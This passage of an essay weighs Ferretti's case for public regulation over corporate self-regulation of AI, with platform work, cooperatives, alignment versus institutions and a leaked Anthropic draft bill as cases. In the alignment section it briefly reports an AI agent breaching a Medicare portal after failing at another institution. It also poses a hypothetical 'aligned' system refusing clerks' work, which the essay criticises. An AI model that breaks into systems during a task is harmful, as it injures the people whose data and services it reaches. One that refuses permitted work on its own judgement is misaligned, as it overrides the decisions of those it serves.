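OpenAI found the breach by searching its own records, and if the new rules punished companies for every breach they found, companies that didn't look would be rewarded. It would be better to punish delay and to count a thorough search as one of the reasonable steps. OpenAI could argue for such a rule without violating Heath's duty, because it would be proposing a better remedy for the externality.

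Ferretti's approach also supports a binding deadline for companies to report incidents, since Australia should not have to rely on a foreign company's goodwill to learn about attacks on its own systems. But public institutions also need to be able to act on the information. After OpenAI's email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity authorities, a delay that a reporting deadline would not have shortened.

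### When the market works and workers still lose

Uber drivers can lose out without any market failure. On a slow day, an employer still has to pay its staff, but a platform that hires drivers as contractors pays only for the journeys they make. If drivers understand and accept this, and no third party suffers, the contract may be efficient even though the drivers carry a risk that the company could bear more easily.

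Ferretti took up this problem in his 2020 article on the platform economy, which he summarised in *Should Uber Become a Worker Cooperative?* on Justice Everywhere. He asks how public authorities should regulate platform businesses to most benefit the least advantaged. His answer depends on how a business uses information technology.

Some businesses run what Ferretti calls clubs. Zipcar members, for example, share cars instead of owning their own. Better software lets more members use the same cars without getting in each other's way, so each pays less. If a car costs £3,000 a year, ten members pay £300 each and twenty pay £150. Ferretti thinks clubs mostly help poorer people by making goods cheaper, and that governments have little reason to change who runs them. Governments might subsidise memberships, support new service points in poor neighbourhoods or teach people to use the apps.

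Platforms such as Uber make it cheaper to find and hire contractors, so companies can contract out work that employees used to do. Ferretti identifies three ways this can hurt the worst off: precarious work replaces good jobs, people who have to change occupation bear the cost, and existing regulations and social protections stop working as intended. Governments could respond with a mitigating strategy of redistributive taxes, retraining, investment in the labour market and adapted social protection. Ferretti argues that this may not be enough, and that governments may also need an organisational strategy, which changes the kind of organisation that runs the platform.

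One of his proposals is to let users take their reputations to another platform. For example, a driver might earn £100 a day in fares and keep £75 after Uber's commission. A rival app takes only 15 per cent, but without her ratings she would earn only £80 in fares there and keep £68, so she stays with Uber. If she could bring her ratings and still earn £100, she would keep £85. Heath could support this reform too, because it reduces Uber's market power.

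Ferretti also proposes subsidies to help cooperative platforms, owned by contractors and users, outcompete investor-owned ones. These subsidies are harder to justify on grounds of efficiency. Belloc (2024), in *A simple comparative model of worker-managed and capital-managed digital platforms*, finds that worker-managed platforms may have lower costs and benefit more from network effects, the advantages a service gains as more people join. But they may still fail because outside capital costs them more, so investor-owned competitors can pay higher wages. If a cooperative saves £1 on each ride through better management but pays £1.50 more in financing costs, it is 50p worse off than its rival. A 50p subsidy would correct a fault in the capital market if lenders charge more only because cooperatives are unfamiliar. But if the higher charge reflects a real risk of default, the subsidy moves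 that risk to taxpayers, and only an argument from fairness could support it.

Ferretti discusses a further objection, based on the liberal presumption that people should be free to organise businesses as they like. On this view, intrusive policies may be justified only if they are necessary for justice, so if taxes and benefits can do as much for the worst off, governments should perhaps leave Uber's ownership alone. Ferretti outlines the kind of arguments that could answer this objection. One possible reply is that drivers need more than money, since a tax credit can top up a driver's income but gives her no say when the platform changes its commission or closes her account.

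Ferretti has long been interested in cooperatives. According to his University of Greenwich profile, his 2016 doctoral dissertation dealt partly with their effect on distribution, and he published an article in 2015 on Mondragon, a large federation of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country. In a chapter written with Axel Gosseries, he compares worker cooperatives with codetermination, in which employees elect part of the board, and with bicameral firms, in which representatives of workers and investors must both agree to major decisions. In a paper in progress, he argues on distributive grounds for promoting federations of cooperatives. Federation may matter because a successful cooperative on its own shares its profits only with its members, so members of struggling cooperatives get none of them.

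### Aligned systems in vulnerable institutions

AI developers often address social harm through value alignment, which means making AI systems operate in line with society's values. Ferretti (2024), in *Value alignment without institutional change cannot prevent the societal risks*, wants to complement this work with attention to institutions. He argues that a society's basic structure influences a new technology's effects, so the same system can have different effects in different countries. In many cases, AI reveals and amplifies an existing institutional weakness rather than creating a new problem. Alignment alone cannot remove the risk in these cases, and the remedy may be a profound change to an institution that seems unrelated to AI.

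Health insurance can illustrate the argument, though the example is not Ferretti's. Two countries adopt the same accurate and honest accounting software, and 1,000 clerks in each lose their jobs. One country provides healthcare to everyone. In the other, people get insurance through their employers, so the clerks lose their medical cover as well as their wages. The software is the same in both countries, and further training would not insure the clerks.

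A defender of alignment might say that this software is not truly aligned, because a system that shared society's values would take the clerks' welfare into account and perhaps refuse to do their work. But then the country would lose the gains from automation in order to protect a badly designed insurance system. The refusal would also settle a question of public policy without any procedure that citizens could accept, which is Ferretti's objection to Facebook's moderation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) proposes, more modestly, that developers should assess possible effects on society during alignment training and monitor the actual effects after deployment. This might reveal the clerks' problem sooner, but a legislature would still have to reform the insurance.

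According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), an AI system that follows its operator's intentions perfectly can still lead to bad outcomes if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. A ride-hailing company's pricing software might do exactly what the company wants by finding the lowest pay that drivers will accept. The paper therefore calls for aligning AI systems and the institutions that shape them at the same time.

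Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, also starts from Rawls, but argues that egalitarian norms apply to AI systems themselves where they shape society's basic structure. On his account, such systems must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. If a government used a biased model to decide benefit claims, more generous benefits would not make the decisions fair.

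The Medicare breach shows why it matters to fix both websites and agents. The agent revealed a weakness the portal already had, much as Ferretti's argument would lead us to expect. A better-defended portal would have kept the agent out. But the agent had already failed at another institution and moved on to an easier target, so securing the portal may only have sent it to another website. Correcting the agent would have protected every website from it, but stronger websites also protect against criminals and other companies' systems.

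Ferretti's central claim survives this test because he says only that alignment *alone* is insufficient where AI exposes an existing vulnerability. His further claim that profound institutional change is necessary looks less secure as a general rule, because a software patch and a staffed telephone line would sometimes be enough. It is more convincing for problems like the clerks' insurance, which no rule about AI would fix. *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (Westerstrand, 2025) likewise uses Rawls's basic structure and concludes that "mere regulation" cannot meet the challenges that such systems and their powerful providers create for democracy.

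### Was the alarm about automation unwarranted?

In *The ethics and politics of artificial intelligence*, a 2021 essay for LSE Business Review, Ferretti found "some unwarranted alarmism" in the debate about automation and the total number of jobs, because more than a century of innovation had brought nothing close to a jobless society. He argued that automation makes goods cheaper, so customers can spend more elsewhere, which creates work. If software saves 1,000 households £50 each on accounting, they can spend £50,000 on restaurants or home repairs, enough for perhaps two jobs.

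Ferretti accepted that some people lose when production changes, and he wanted governments to provide adequate unemployment benefits, retraining and public investment in labour markets. He also warned that people who already hold power can use new technology to increase it.

The spillover argument assumes that the new demand will be for work that people still do better or more cheaply than machines. That was reasonable for a loom or a spreadsheet, which could do only a few things, but it is much less safe for general-purpose AI, which might also take over the bookings, advertising and design work that the extra restaurant customers create. The owners of the software may also keep most of the savings, leaving households with little extra to spend.

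Evidence from particular occupations cannot by itself show whether Ferretti is right. He expected some workers to lose their jobs, so a fall in hiring of junior programmers would fit his view if demand for other workers rose. A lasting fall in the share of adults with paid work, not explained by a recession or an ageing population, would be strong evidence against his view. A long decline in wages as a share of national income would be too, because his argument depends on ordinary customers having money to spend.

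If the spillovers failed, part of his 2021 programme would fail too. Retraining helps only when there are jobs to train for, and taxes on wages cannot pay for unemployment benefits if few people earn wages. Governments would have to rely much more on taxing profits or on spreading the ownership of companies. Worker cooperatives would help only partly, because a firm that needs hardly any workers would share its profits among very few members.

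## What should a firm do when regulation is missing or weak?

Ferretti's basic advice to firms is to follow the rules, but legislators often haven't written adequate ones for AI. In that case, he holds, firms should make it their ethical priority to help governments build the missing regulation. In his summary on Justice Everywhere, he calls improving public institutions and regulation the "first-best strategy". He ranks self-regulation second and considers it permissible only when the first strategy is not possible.

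He names three ways to pursue the first strategy, one for each of his arguments for giving government the first responsibility. Where a government lacks legitimacy, firms should help it become more legitimate. Where binding law is missing, they should push for it to be adopted quickly, so that the whole industry has to comply. Where lawmakers don't understand the technology, firms should give them the information they need. An AI company might argue publicly for an independent regulator, endorse a bill that would fine it for hiding accidents, and show officials the results of its safety tests.

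Heath asks only that firms not oppose rules that would correct a market failure, so a company that stays out of the debate on such a rule has complied. By Ferretti's standard, it has neglected its main duty, especially if it knows something that would change the debate. For example, legislators might believe that a model's filters against questions about weapons fail once in 10,000 attempts, when the developer's own tests show one failure in 50. Heath's requirement would let the developer keep those results to itself. Ferretti's duty also covers more laws than Heath's, including rules that serve justice without making any market more efficient.

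A positive duty is useful because firms can free-ride on one another's efforts to get good laws passed. For example, a privacy law might be worth £1 million to each of ten honest firms, because it would end the advantage of their dishonest rivals, while making the case for it to legislators would cost £3 million. The ten firms would gain £7 million in total after that cost, but none would pay the £3 million alone, and each would prefer that the others paid. If all ten accept a duty to help, each can contribute £300,000. Ferretti's ranking does not settle how much a firm has to spend, but a start-up with five employees could not reasonably be expected to run a policy department.

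### While legislators are still at work

A law may take years to pass, but a firm has to decide now whether to release a product. In the same Justice Everywhere post, Ferretti observes that until regulation catches up, businesses "seem to have no choice but to self-regulate". He therefore can't mean the ranking literally, since it would then forbid a company that can still campaign for a safety law from adopting its own safety rules until the law passed.

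The ranking is more sensible if it exempts ordinary precautions. A firm owes people protection from its own products whether or not a law is coming, and it needs no permission to provide it. The ranking makes better sense for rules that settle a contested public question, such as what counts as hate speech. A firm that must act on such a question before legislators do should treat its answer as provisional. It can publish its rule, let outsiders check whether it follows it, and ask legislators to replace it with one that also binds its rivals, but it must not use its own code as an argument against legislation.

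Heath gives firms more guidance than Ferretti does on what these interim rules should contain. His test is what an ideal regulator would require, but managers may often be unable to apply it.

### What a firm can know

In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue imagine a firm that saves money by dumping toxic waste in a river, which harms customers who live downstream. The efficient level of pollution may be above zero, because dumping also makes the product cheaper for the same customers. To find that level, the firm would have to know how much these customers would pay for cleaner water, which it could learn only from a perfectly competitive market. Endörfer and Larue conclude that the market failures approach is too demanding if it requires firms to aim for the best result that a perfect market could reach.

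Heath falls back on the claim that every voluntary exchange makes both sides better off, so markets do good through many small gains even if they never reach the optimum. Endörfer and Larue reply that this standard is too weak. A monopolist's customers are also better off than they would be without the product, so if mutual benefit were all that mattered, Heath would have no reason to forbid firms from exploiting market power. An exchange can also benefit both sides while hurting other people through its effect on prices. When a new office brings well-paid engineers to a town, they and their landlords gain from the leases they sign, but rents may rise for everyone else.

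The objection that the approach asks too much of firms is weaker when a firm knows roughly how much harm it does. The £1 filter prevented an estimated £4 of damage, and that estimate would have to be four times too high to change the answer. For advanced AI, estimates are often much less certain. If a safety measure costs £10 million and would prevent harm worth anything from £1 million to £1 billion, asking what an ideal regulator would require doesn't tell the firm what to do.

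Endörfer and Larue also doubt Heath's proposal that firms exercise restraint wherever the state fails to correct a market failure. If the state fails because it lacks information, firms may lack it too. The same objection could apply to Ferretti, whose second-best strategy also relies on firms where the state falls short. He could answer that firms often have the information the state lacks. Neither the state nor the firm knows what people by the river would pay for clean water, but an AI company knows how its own model performed in tests, and it can act on that knowledge and pass it on.

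Endörfer and Larue suggest a less demanding rule. Firms could make any mutually beneficial transaction as long as they did not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and did not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. This is easier to apply than Heath's standard, because the river firm only has to ask whether its waste will make people seriously ill. But Endörfer and Larue also worry about Ann, who grows red apples and starves when fashion turns to blue ones and she loses her only income. The rule as they first state it seems not to protect her, because nobody has exploited a market failure. Ann needs a welfare state, and under Ferretti's ranking the blue-apple growers should at least support one.

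### Whose judgement should fill the gap?

Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, finds Heath's theory the most compelling in business ethics, but thinks it leaves managers far more choice than it appears to. One reason is the theorem of the second best. Heath has compared critics who raise it to medical students who hear hoofbeats and think of zebras, since in practice pollution and price-fixing are almost always bad. Bennett's counterexample is OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states, which has kept a polluting fuel expensive. He thinks the result would probably have been worse if producers had refused on moral grounds to fix prices.

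Firms would keep some of this discretion even with better information. A fizzy-drinks company with market power might be able to charge £1 or £1.50 a can. Customers who are happy with how much they drink prefer £1. Others keep drinking more than they want to, and £1.50 would help them cut down. Both prices may be Pareto-efficient, in which case the company cannot use efficiency to decide which customers to favour. An AI company has a similar choice when it decides how freely a chatbot should answer medical questions. A cautious setting protects people who would misread the answer, and a permissive one helps people who would understand it and can't afford a doctor.

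Bennett objects to leaving such choices to managers because the choices are morally charged, affect many people, and in a democracy ought to go through some democratic process. Friedman similarly argued that an executive who pursues social goals becomes in effect a civil servant, whom voters should be able to choose, and he took this as a reason for executives to stick to profit. Bennett instead wants managers to look for democratic guidance. They can find some in the spirit of existing law, where a legislature has settled on a single text, but statutes don't cover most of the questions managers face. They can also look to public debate, which never ends in a vote but often deals with the practices of particular firms. Bennett advises managers to follow the political process where it has reached a decision, but expects them to depend more on public debate.

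Ferretti's ranking needs something like this, because the ranking determines when a firm may regulate itself but not whose values should shape the rules. A chatbot developer could publish draft rules on medical questions, invite doctors and patients' groups to object, and explain which objections it accepted, though it would still decide whose objections counted. Bennett also acknowledges that unequal spending distorts public debate, so if a company pays for think tanks and advertising on AI policy, the public views it hears may partly reflect its own spending.

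### A company helps to write the law

Money and expertise matter even more in legislation. Ferretti wants firms to give lawmakers information and support, but the firms with the most to offer also have the most to gain from regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A company can influence the rules this way without lying, by choosing which tests to show, suggesting a definition that excludes its own products, or recommending paperwork that it can afford but its smaller rivals cannot.

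In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been circulating in the US Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

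Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft "much weaker" and thought it put the company's business interests above safety. He feared that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later.

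One complaint was about the independent evaluators who would check the models. They would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. For example, if a thorough evaluation takes three months and costs $5 million, and a quick one takes two weeks and costs $500,000, a company in a hurry will hire the quick evaluator even though neither fee depends on the result. A licence that required a minimum set of tests would remove the temptation to choose a less thorough evaluator.

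Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticises in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Anthropic had advocated the underlying ideas for months and that policymakers wanted to know how those ideas might look as a bill. He said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices, and that it did not include everything Anthropic ultimately wanted in law. Some of Anthropic's ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language. Anthropic also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, so the draft showed what Anthropic would settle for.

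Some of the terms are defensible. The damage thresholds mirror those in California's AI laws, and requiring a court's approval could protect a company from a government that wanted to punish it for its politics. But an emergency order that expired after two weeks unless a court upheld it would give much of the same protection, and it would let officials act on a growing danger without first winning a case.

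The draft does not prove that Anthropic set out to capture its regulator. A company that sincerely wanted strong rules might still offer a modest bill because it expected a strong one to fail. Suppose a strong bill would prevent 80 per cent of the harm from dangerous models and has a 30 per cent chance of passing, while a modest bill would prevent 40 per cent and has a 70 per cent chance. On average, the modest bill prevents 28 per cent of the harm and the strong one 24. But if state laws already prevent 15 per cent, and would be replaced only if the bill passed, the averages rise to 32.5 per cent for the modest bill and 34.5 for the strong one. The strong bill is then the better choice, but the comparison depends on political forecasts that a company can easily bend in its own favour.

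Legislators should therefore make this judgement themselves, after hearing from both the company and its critics. Ferretti prefers governments partly because they can offer publicity and transparency, so a firm that follows him should not ask lawmakers in private for terms it hasn't defended in public. Anthropic had published its general proposals, but the public saw the text of the bill only because of a leak. Heath's duty also rules out proposing a weak bill to block a stronger one.

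### A six-week delay

Anthropic has also restrained itself without waiting for Congress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

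The estimate supports Ferretti's view that one firm's restraint is a poor substitute for law. Rivals can keep training, and no regulator can make Anthropic keep to its timetable. But the estimate measures only timing. If the company uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal or easier to control, the benefit may be much larger than three extra days.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei once again asked the federal government to impose his proposed rules on all frontier AI companies, so he was not offering the delay as an alternative to regulation. She adds that his proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. On the more sensible reading of Ferretti's ranking, a firm should do as Anthropic did and take precautions while campaigning for a binding law. If Anthropic published what the extra security work involved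 and what it cost, lawmakers could better judge whether to require the same of every company.

### Decisions inside the company

In *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, Maclure and Morin-Martel call for both binding law and reform inside AI organisations. They reject the cynical view that AI ethics can lead only to "ethics washing", a show of good intentions that changes nothing. But they think organisations should prioritise designing their procedures over instilling principles in individual practitioners. An engineer who cares about fairness may still be unable to stop a launch if her manager's bonus depends on it. If no model could ship without the approval of a safety team that answered to the board, she could take her objection to that team.

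On their account, such arrangements need legal support. Law gives organisations a motive to adopt them and helps settle what broad principles mean. For example, fairness could require a hiring model to recommend men and women at the same rate, or to be equally accurate for both. Where these requirements conflict, a company can pick whichever its model already satisfies, unless a statute makes the choice for everyone.

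Ferretti ranks self-regulation below legal regulation, as a fallback for when firms cannot get adequate law. Maclure and Morin-Martel argue that companies need good internal procedures even when the law is adequate, because engineers and managers have to put it into practice. They are right, since a legal duty to take "reasonable steps" achieves little in a company where nobody has the authority to take them. Ferretti can accept this and keep his ranking, provided that the ranking concerns who sets public standards and leaves firms to organise themselves to meet them. Anthropic's delay shows why internal procedures matter, because a chief executive who announces a pause can also call it off. The next pause would depend less on one person's judgement if a security team had to approve each large training run and the law protected its members when they told a regulator that someone had overruled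 them.
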